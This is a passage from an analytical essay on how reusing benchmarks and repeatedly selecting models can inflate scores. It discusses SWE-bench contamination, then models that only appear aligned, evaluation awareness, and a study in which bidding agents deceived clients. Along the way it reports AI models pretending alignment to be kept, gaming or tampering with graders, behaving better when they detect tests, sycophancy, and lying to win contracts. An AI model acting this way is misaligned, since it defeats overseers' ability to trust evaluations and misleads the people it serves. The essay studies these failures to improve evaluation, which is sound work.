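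With task scores, the final router came first on the reused questions in an average of 95 per cent of trials, compared with 49 per cent with overall records. It never came first on fresh questions. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions designed to exploit the test, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The experiment still weakens the argument that looking only at improvements is enough protection.

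A more basic difference is that the image and Kaggle studies check whether a score holds up on new items of the same kind, not whether it measures what people want. That distinction matters little for image recognition, since correctly naming a photograph is most of the task, but it may matter much more for alignment. Suppose every item in a test is an obviously dangerous request in one short message. Over several generations, a line of models could come to refuse all such messages while still helping when the same danger emerges over a long conversation. The score wouldn't drop on new items in the same format, so a developer might conclude that reusing the test had done no harm.

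The evidence from images and competitions therefore makes it less likely that luck will accumulate as much as it could in the worst case in alignment tests, especially large ones. But we can learn very little from it about whether the tests continue to track alignment. A model may also recognise a familiar format as a test, which an image classifier can't do.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, failed for reasons other than luck. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, then writes a change to fix it. The change must pass every test in an automated set that the model does not see. After the benchmark's release in August 2024, developers routinely reported their models' scores on it.

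OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark for that purpose. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported.

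The review found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the checks required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem could be solved in many ways, but its checks required a function named get_annotation that was not in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the checks covered work that was not in the description. One of these problems was based on a code change that repaired three faults, but its description covered only one, so a model that repaired only that fault would fail. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other defects.

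OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, an ideal programmer would score about 84 per cent, three points above the best model at the time.

Some models had inside knowledge of the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the checks needed a setting that the problem description did not make clear, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some original problems or repairs, in some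 cases word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check whether GPT-5 had given away hints in the strongest examples. OpenAI also reports evidence that exposure to a problem makes success more likely, but it does not say how many points this adds to a score.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because contaminated problems can make rival models look better. Outsiders therefore have reason to repeat the audit. But anyone can inspect the defects, and OpenAI found that its own model was contaminated too.

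People often call all such failures overfitting, but they have different causes and require different checks. Contamination means that the questions or answers were in the model's training data, and it can inflate the score of even the first model tested. A developer can look for it by asking the model to recall the problems. Test defects are mistakes in the questions or the grading, and finding them requires people who can judge the answers. Overfitting by selection happens when developers keep candidates that did well by luck, even if no model was trained on the questions. It appears as a drop in scores on new, equally difficult questions, when recall of the old questions cannot explain the drop.

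OpenAI's audit is strong evidence of contamination and test defects, but it did not measure overfitting by selection. These three problems can reinforce one another. When defective checks reject correct solutions, a model that has seen the expected answer gains an advantage. A developer who uses the benchmark to choose among training recipes will then tend, unintentionally, to keep the recipe whose data contains more of the benchmark's solutions. Later models trained on that data will have the same advantage.

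OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer signs of contamination. It later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Much of that may be real progress, but a new test can leave little room for improvement after a few model releases.

### Hiding the test

Keeping questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination, and it prevents developers from studying the items they failed. Secrecy does not prevent overfitting by selection if developers keep submitting candidates and receiving scores. Kaggle's private scores are reliable mainly because competitors can't respond to them until the competition is over. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find defects in the questions.

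*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses a developer who improves only what it expects the test to cover. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a secret collection, the developer does best by improving on everything that might appear. But each round reveals some of the tasks, so the developer gradually learns where to specialise.

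Their formula shows the trade-off between limiting the harm from specialising and measuring models precisely. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant tasks, and a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points. If each round uses 50 tasks, the average score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the upper limit on the harm reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. With ten tasks per round, that takes 100 rounds, but the standard error rises to 6.3 points, so the ranking of similar models is mostly noise. Truong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task, because drawing new questions from the same collection only delays the problem.

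### Limiting feedback

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism lets developers submit as many candidates as they like but restricts what they learn. The evaluator sets a margin, for example one percentage point. If a candidate beats the best earlier score by more than the margin, the evaluator publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the previous best score, so the developer can't tell whether the candidate came close or did badly.

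This works because the number of improvements is limited. With a margin of one point, a score can improve at most about 100 times between 0 and 100 per cent, however many candidates the developer submits. There are therefore far fewer possible histories of published scores than with full feedback, and the counting argument that limited the luck in ten rounds of selection applies here too. The error is at most of the order of (ln(km)/m)^(1/3), so it hardly grows with the number of candidates.

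In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's normal scoring greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy, while the Ladder stayed within the error expected from comparing so many random guesses. Blum and Hardt then applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, so the restriction would have done little harm in that contest.

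The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 100 candidates, the formula gives about 0.2 before constants, not much better than the 0.3 for unrestricted feedback. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. The Ladder also assumes each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs can grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

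Requiring a minimum margin of improvement helps less when there are several criteria. Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on one of their benchmarks. The attacker still produced a false winner in 67 per cent of trials when it saw task scores, compared with 8 per cent when it saw only the overall score. Larger margins reduced the number of false winners but also hid real improvements.

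The strictest version reports only whether a candidate should replace the current model. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes this for self-improving AI agents that reuse a benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Its method spreads a fixed allowance for error over every possible history of decisions, so each test remains valid. A company using this rule would need separate teams for testing and training, and the training team would not see which answers had failed. Engineers rely on those answers to find and fix faults, so the rule suits a final release test better than everyday development.

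### Replacing tests and adding others

If every round uses new questions, a model's luck on one round's questions does not help its successors in the next. A developer with 1,000 questions could use 100 in each of ten rounds instead of reusing them all. Using fewer questions per round raises the standard error of a score near 50 per cent from 1.6 points to 5, so the developer will more often keep the wrong candidate. Writing more questions avoids this but is slow. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems independently, and the set still contained dozens of serious defects.

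Replacing the test also makes progress harder to follow. Recht and colleagues tried to match the original tests exactly and still produced harder ones. A developer who compared last year's score on the old test with this year's score on the new one could mistake the added difficulty for a decline in the models. The developer can avoid this by running last year's model on the new test, if that model has been kept.

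Adding tests also helps, as long as they don't share blind spots. But publishing every score gives developers more to select on. A developer can limit this by setting a rule in advance for combining the tests into one decision.

### Disclosing rejected candidates

Readers can judge a published score better if they know how many candidates the developer compared and how those candidates scored. Suppose 100 candidates have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, on a test whose chance error is 1.6 points. Chance accounts for 2.56 of the scores' variance of 4, so only 36 per cent of the winner's lead over the average candidate is likely to remain on new questions.

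For reused tests, the disclosure would have to cover earlier generations, because selecting them may also have added luck to the current score. Companies may object that this would reveal their failed ideas to competitors, and outsiders would struggle to check that the list was complete. An auditor with access to the company's experiment records would reduce both problems. Disclosure lets people discount a score for luck, but not for a habit that the test wrongly rewards.

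### Incidents after release

Faults that appear after release are evidence that the developer did not use to choose the model. OpenAI's standard tests missed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which became apparent after release. Real use also covers far more situations than any test. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 items has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but a product with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases in that time.

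When a developer relies on incident reports, some people may be harmed before it learns of a fault. Reports are also uneven, since users notice flattery more easily than a subtle mistake in a long piece of code, and they can't report a deception that succeeds. Incidents also stop being independent evidence once the developer adds them to its tests and chooses new models by the results. After that, good performance on those cases shows less about faults that nobody has reported.

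A developer can still use incidents to check whether its tests are working. If alignment scores rise over three generations but serious incidents per million conversations do not fall, the scores may have stopped tracking alignment. The developer has to compare incident rates for similar kinds of use, because people give newer models longer and riskier tasks, which could raise the overall rate even if the models had improved.

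## Whether repeated testing favours models that only appear aligned

Fresh questions can remove luck from a score, but they don't show why a model answered well. One model may refuse to help with a forgery because it aims to prevent harm, and another because it aims to be the model its makers keep. If both refuse in every test, they get the same score, and a developer who relies on the score has no basis for choosing between them.

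### Two motives behind the same behaviour

In 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the behavioural selection model, which applies the idea of selection to motives. In this model, a motive spreads to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads developers to keep the models that have it. Two motives that cause the same behaviour wherever developers look therefore spread equally well, even if they would cause very different behaviour elsewhere.

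Suppose that one candidate in ten is a pretender, a model that behaves well only so that developers will keep it. Pretenders and aligned models both pass the alignment test 90 per cent of the time. The odds that a passing model is a pretender are then still 1 to 9, whether it has passed one test or ten. The number of pretenders then depends on how often training produces them.

Pretence can also spread by chance. In the ten-by-ten example, suppose nine candidates in each batch have their parent's motive and one has the other. If motive does not affect the score, a line that starts with a genuinely aligned model has a 45 per cent chance of ending with a pretender after ten rounds. This is drift, and it also brings some lines back to genuine alignment.

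If pretence raises the score, the effect becomes adversarial in the sense of Goodhart's law. The chance of ending with a pretender after ten rounds rises to 77 per cent if pretenders score half a standard deviation higher on average, and falls to 17 per cent if they score half a standard deviation lower. A single choice among 100 candidates, ten of them pretenders with the same advantage, picks a pretender 27 per cent of the time. The inputs are invented, but the results show that a modest scoring advantage has a much larger effect under cumulative selection, provided that successors usually inherit the motive and new pretenders keep appearing.

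A model that only appears aligned gains points over an aligned model wherever a test penalises good behaviour, such as admitting a mistake. But it also has to work out what the grader wants in each case, and it loses points when it guesses wrong. Whether pretending raises its score therefore depends on how accurate the test is and how well the model can predict it. Pretending does harm only if the model behaves worse when it doesn't expect to be tested.

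### Eicher's simulation with mutation

Eicher calls a belief held by a model in the simulation deceptive if its alignment signal, the part that affects the test score, is positive but its true value is negative. The models do not plan to deceive. A model's chance of leaving copies is proportional to e^(β × score), where β is the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is 1.1 times as likely to leave a copy when β is 1, and 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

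In the simplest version, where signal and true value follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

If beliefs' test signals are uncorrelated with their true values, 25 per cent of beliefs start out deceptive, with a good signal but a negative true value. By the end of the simulations, this share had risen to about 35 per cent. Selection never favoured a deceptive belief over a benign one with the same signal. The share rose because selection removed beliefs with poor signals, half of which had a positive true value. If it had removed all of them, half of the remaining beliefs would have been deceptive.

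In this version, which had no mutation, the average final true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 for every value of β that Eicher tried, and the deceptive share stayed between 19 and 21 per cent.

Later versions drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 for both signal and true value. Deceptive beliefs had the same average signal but an average true value of −0.7, and neutral beliefs had low positive averages for both. The final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 per cent when the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, and 55 per cent when it supplied 50 per cent.

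The true increase in deceptive beliefs is probably much smaller than the threefold rise from 10 to 32 per cent, because the two figures measure different things. The 10 per cent is the size of one cluster, while the 32 per cent includes every belief in any cluster with a positive signal and a negative true value. Many neutral beliefs fit that description because their average true value is only 0.1. If beliefs in each cluster varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other two clusters were equally large, about 23 per cent of beliefs would have counted as deceptive before any selection.

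Eicher then added mutation, which replaced some of a child's beliefs with random ones from the whole pool. This resembles a developer fine-tuning a model or changing its data. Under the strongest selection, the average test score reached 0.962, compared with 0.698 without mutation. The average true value was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest.

Mutation therefore raised the score by 38 per cent without a matching gain in true value. The small decline under stronger selection does not seem to come from mutation, because the three-cluster version without mutation had a similar decline, from −0.048 to −0.080.

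### Which changes reduced deception

Eicher also compared several changes to the test with a baseline of an unchanged test. One change replaced questions over time to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. On its own, it left the test score about the same and lowered true value by 0.060. Eicher suggests that this targeting may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts.

Another change gradually improved detection by strengthening the correlation between signal and true value. The deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points. True value rose by 0.048, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The average test score fell by 0.101, which Eicher counts as an economic cost because high-scoring models attract more users. But the same models score lower on a stricter test, so the drop doesn't show that anyone got a worse product.

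Combining better detection, changing questions and mutation worked best. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, true value rose by 0.122 and the test score stayed about the same. The paper's conclusion lists the score among the significant improvements, but its own statistical test found no significant change. The combination probably worked best because mutation supplied replacements for the deceptive beliefs that scored lower under better detection. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so better detection and mutation might have done as well without changing the questions.

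### What the simulation assumes

The main result follows closely from how Eicher set up the clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, so selecting by signal mostly removes neutral beliefs and keeps the other two. When all three clusters were the same size, the final true value was −0.004, about what an equal mixture of benign and deceptive beliefs would give. If deceptive beliefs had weaker signals, the simulation would have produced better models.

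The simulation also leaves out some ways developers correct mistakes. Harmful beliefs never cause an incident that leads someone to withdraw a model, and nobody examines a belief except through the test. Nor does it include models that recognise the test and change their behaviour in response, which could make the test less reliable. Eicher proposes adding models that seek a high test signal whatever their true value, to include the adversarial effect. The simulation shows how much a score can rise while true value stays flat, but not how often real tests give harmful and helpful traits the same score.

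### Harris's theorem on capability and deception

Harris obtains a stronger result by assuming that deception adds to a program's fitness. In his model of self-designing programs, fitness is the computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants, so a program that impresses people leaves more descendants.

The theorem assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of leaving a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Under these conditions, the population's average fitness converges on the highest level that any line of descent can reach or approach.

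The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the upper limit is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the locked copies with fitness above 1.9. They multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation, and none of their descendants leave the group. Programs outside the group with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with higher fitness have at least a tenth of their offspring in the locked group, so each leaves at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 offspring outside it. The locked group therefore grows faster and eventually takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so average fitness must approach 2.

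Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. He assumes that programs inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse at designing a capable successor. Total fitness can then reach its maximum only when both parts do, and selection drives both capability and deception to their highest reachable levels.

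Without locked copies, a population can lose the fitness it has gained, or even go extinct. It is not enough to guarantee that every program has some chance of leaving a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris constructs a population that meets this weaker condition, yet its average fitness moves between two levels forever. Without an upper limit on fitness, one new program can outgrow all the earlier locked copies while most of its own successors are useless. Unfit programs can then remain a large share of the population even as average fitness reaches new highs.

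The conclusion about deception depends most on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. Suppose capability adds at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 4, but each unit of deception lowers capability by two units. A fully deceptive program then has a fitness of 2 + 4 = 6, while an honest one has 10, so selection removes deception. If each unit of deception lowers capability by only half a unit, the fully deceptive program has a fitness of 8 + 4 = 12, so selection maximises deception and makes the programs less capable. The assumption that the two traits simply add together matters less, because any rule that rewards both gives the highest fitness to a program with the most of each.

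AI developers have something like locked copies, since they can store a model's weights and run them unchanged for years. But a stored model's fitness changes when competitors improve or evaluators learn to recognise its deceptions. In Harris's model, evaluators never learn, so a deception that works once keeps working.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long this can take. In the example, if the best locked copies have a fitness of 1.95 and everything else grows at 1.9, the locked group takes 177 generations to grow a hundredfold relative to the rest. At one generation a year, people would have plenty of time to change how they allocate computing power.

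The fittest programs may also be of little use to people. Harris proves that, if the average usefulness of a program varies smoothly with its fitness and has no extreme values, the expected usefulness of the population approaches the level at maximum fitness. That level could be low if the fittest programs owe much of their fitness to deception.

### Penalties that reward appearances

Lo and Zhao's result that penalties for bad behaviour can be too severe comes from comparing four types of AI system. The self-directed type spends all its resources on its own growth, and the compliant type gives up a share c of its growth to help people. The display type is also self-directed but spends an amount c_D on looking aligned. The escape type spends an amount c_E to grow outside the channels that people control.

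Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems with probability ε, and cut the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed by a fraction π. The display and escape types always avoid the penalty. Relative to a self-directed system under no penalty, the types grow at these rates:

self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π

compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)

display: 1 − c_D

escape: 1 − c_E

Lo and Zhao illustrate this with an example in which helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, looking aligned by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, and the error rate is 10 per cent. The table gives their results for three penalties and adds a penalty of 1, which means discarding every model that fails.

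| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Display |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Display |

Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. With a lighter penalty, self-directed systems grow faster. With a heavier one, systems that only look aligned grow faster, because evaluators never penalise them but sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake. This is the same advantage as in the example where evaders always passed the test and aligned models sometimes failed by accident.

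More accurate evaluation can remove the upper limit on the penalty. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, compliance grows fastest under any penalty above about 0.11, including outright rejection. At an error rate of 20 per cent, compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.16 and 0.28, and at 30 per cent no penalty achieves this. A developer who plans to discard every failing model should therefore first measure how often its test fails good models.

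The result also depends on how much pretence costs and how often evaluators detect it. If looking aligned costs less than being aligned, no penalty makes compliance the best strategy. In the example, compliance costs less than display, so it always does better if evaluators catch display systems as often as they wrongly punish compliant ones. Lo and Zhao chose these costs for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a line of commercial models.

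Even where pretence wins, it may spread slowly. Under outright rejection, the display type grows about 5 per cent faster per generation than the compliant type. If it starts at 1 per cent of the two types combined, it needs about 95 generations to reach half. A developer could improve the test many times before then, although a much less demanding form of pretence would spread faster.

Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when the restrictions end. A population of display systems has looked aligned but been self-directed all along, so when the penalties disappear, people discover behaviour that was already common. This can happen without any system planning a betrayal.

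Rewards can support genuine alignment when people can tell which systems deserve them. Lo and Zhao model failures that strike a whole lineage at once, after which people help some of its systems to recover, favouring those that behaved well. In one example, such a failure occurs in 2 per cent of AI generations, helping people reduces growth by 5 per cent, and systems cannot recover without human help. If people identify helpful systems perfectly, selection favours lineages that act helpfully 40 per cent of the time. If people are right less than about 78 per cent of the time, selection favours no helpful behaviour at all. The model assumes that systems that only look aligned can pass the deployment test, but that people can detect them through the later observation that guides the rewards.

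### Agents competing for contracts

The models above represent pretence as a number, but Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, looked for pretence in the behaviour of language models. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two AI agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile with its real abilities, costs and delivery times, but the client saw only the agents' public statements. An auditor with access to the profiles counted the false claims. GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor.

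The researchers tested six models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Preview. After a session, an agent reviewed the exchange and the outcome, then rewrote its own instructions before bidding again. The model's weights did not change. The table gives the range across the six models in the neutral condition, where the researchers gave no guidance on whether the new strategy should be honest.

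| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 36–64% | 48–78% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes self-improving agents towards deception. After revising their instructions, the agents lied in more of their turns, and every model won more contracts. In their written reflections in the neutral condition, Gemini chose deception in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. When asked to assess themselves, the agents correctly labelled all their deceptive statements, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

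It is less clear that lying caused the wins. On average across the six models, the share of sessions with a falsehood rose only from 88 to 94 per cent after the revision, while the share of contracts won rose from 6 to 37 per cent. The agents may also have learned to answer the client's needs more directly or to argue better. In the single-turn sessions before any revision, permission to deceive raised GPT-5's share of turns with a falsehood from 64 to 78 per cent, but its share of contracts won rose only from 6 to 8 per cent.

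The researchers also told some agents to revise their strategies towards honesty and others towards deception. Gemini won every contract after revising towards honesty. But in this condition Gemini and Kimi, another of the six models, made more than five distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral one. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as more intense rhetoric, although their measure counts false claims. The agents told to be more honest were therefore too deceptive to show whether honesty wins contracts.

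When the researchers tested strategies from one scenario in nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won every contract with strategies revised towards deception. Qwen won 67 per cent of contracts with a strategy revised towards honesty. If each result comes from nine contests, Qwen's two strategies differ by only three wins, which could easily be chance.

*Evolving Deception* calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment did not test stability. Each agent revised its instructions once, and the researchers neither copied successful agents nor discarded unsuccessful ones. The process was closer to learning from one result than to selection over generations. Even so, this kind of learning could produce deceptive agents for later selection to act on. A developer who kept the bidding agents that won the most contracts would be choosing among agents that nearly all lied, using a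 measure that did not penalise lying.

### Taking people out of the judgement

Harris proposes to reduce selection for deception by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. In his model, deceiving evaluators then no longer increases fitness, though nothing removes deception either. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit faults in the task.

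In the bidding game, a language model chose the winner instead of a human, but agents could still gain by misleading it because it could not check their claims against the facts. Automatic checks avoid this problem only if they examine the result itself. For example, when a test runs a piece of code and inspects its output, a confident description does not affect the score. But the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified still rewarded models that remembered details of the expected answer, and OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with an automatic grading system.

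Objective criteria also suit some qualities much better than others. A developer can check automatically whether a program sorts a list or a proof is valid, but no comparable check can establish that a model would remain honest in a situation nobody has tested. Selecting only on objective tasks would remove both the pressure to look aligned and any selection for alignment itself. The proposal is therefore most useful for capability tests, where a developer can replace a grader's impression with a check of the work, and alignment would still have to be judged by other means.

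### Evaluation awareness in real models

Pretence can raise a real model's score only if the model has some way to tell tests from ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. Such measurements usually count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. They can therefore miss awareness that the model does not write down, and a model can appear to have become more aware when it has only started to write more about its circumstances.

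A rough calculation shows how much an increase of this size could affect selection. Suppose two models would each misbehave on 10 per cent of test items, but behave well whenever they recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognises the test 2 per cent of the time fails 9.8 per cent of the items, and one that recognises it 20.6 per cent of the time fails 7.9 per cent. On a test with 300 items, the more aware model would get the better score about 79 per cent of the time, although both are equally likely to misbehave in ordinary use. The advantage would be smaller if recognising the test only sometimes changed a model's behaviour.

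The OpenAI result shows that training can produce the variation in awareness that selection would need. It comes from changes within a single training run, so it cannot show that developers selected aware models over unaware ones. But if one training recipe produces more awareness than another and developers choose recipes by alignment scores, they could make awareness more common across models without noticing.

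When developers release new models, they publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran. If the cards for successive models showed rising evaluation awareness, selection would be only one possible cause. More capable models may be better at spotting artificial situations because they are better at inference in general. Newer training data contains more discussion of AI tests, and models may learn from practice tasks what artificial settings look like. The figures would also be hard to compare if a developer had changed the test or how it counted awareness between releases.

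To tell whether selection contributed, a developer would need to measure the candidates it rejected as well as the one it released. Suppose that ten candidates recognise a test 12 per cent of the time on average, the released model does so 18 per cent of the time, and the next batch averages 16 per cent. The released model was six points above its batch's average, and at most four of those points carried over to the next batch. If the released model had also been at 12 per cent and the next batch still averaged 16 per cent, the whole rise would have come from changes made between the two batches. The released model's lead over its batch corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation, and the change from that model to the next batch's average corresponds to the transmission term. System cards that cover only released models could look the same in both cases.

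The winner of one such comparison might be unusually aware by chance, so the developer could repeat the comparison over many batches. The developer could also score the same candidates on tests that they rarely recognise. If the more aware candidates did better only on the recognisable tests, awareness would probably be raising their scores, but if they had the same lead on both, they might simply be better models.
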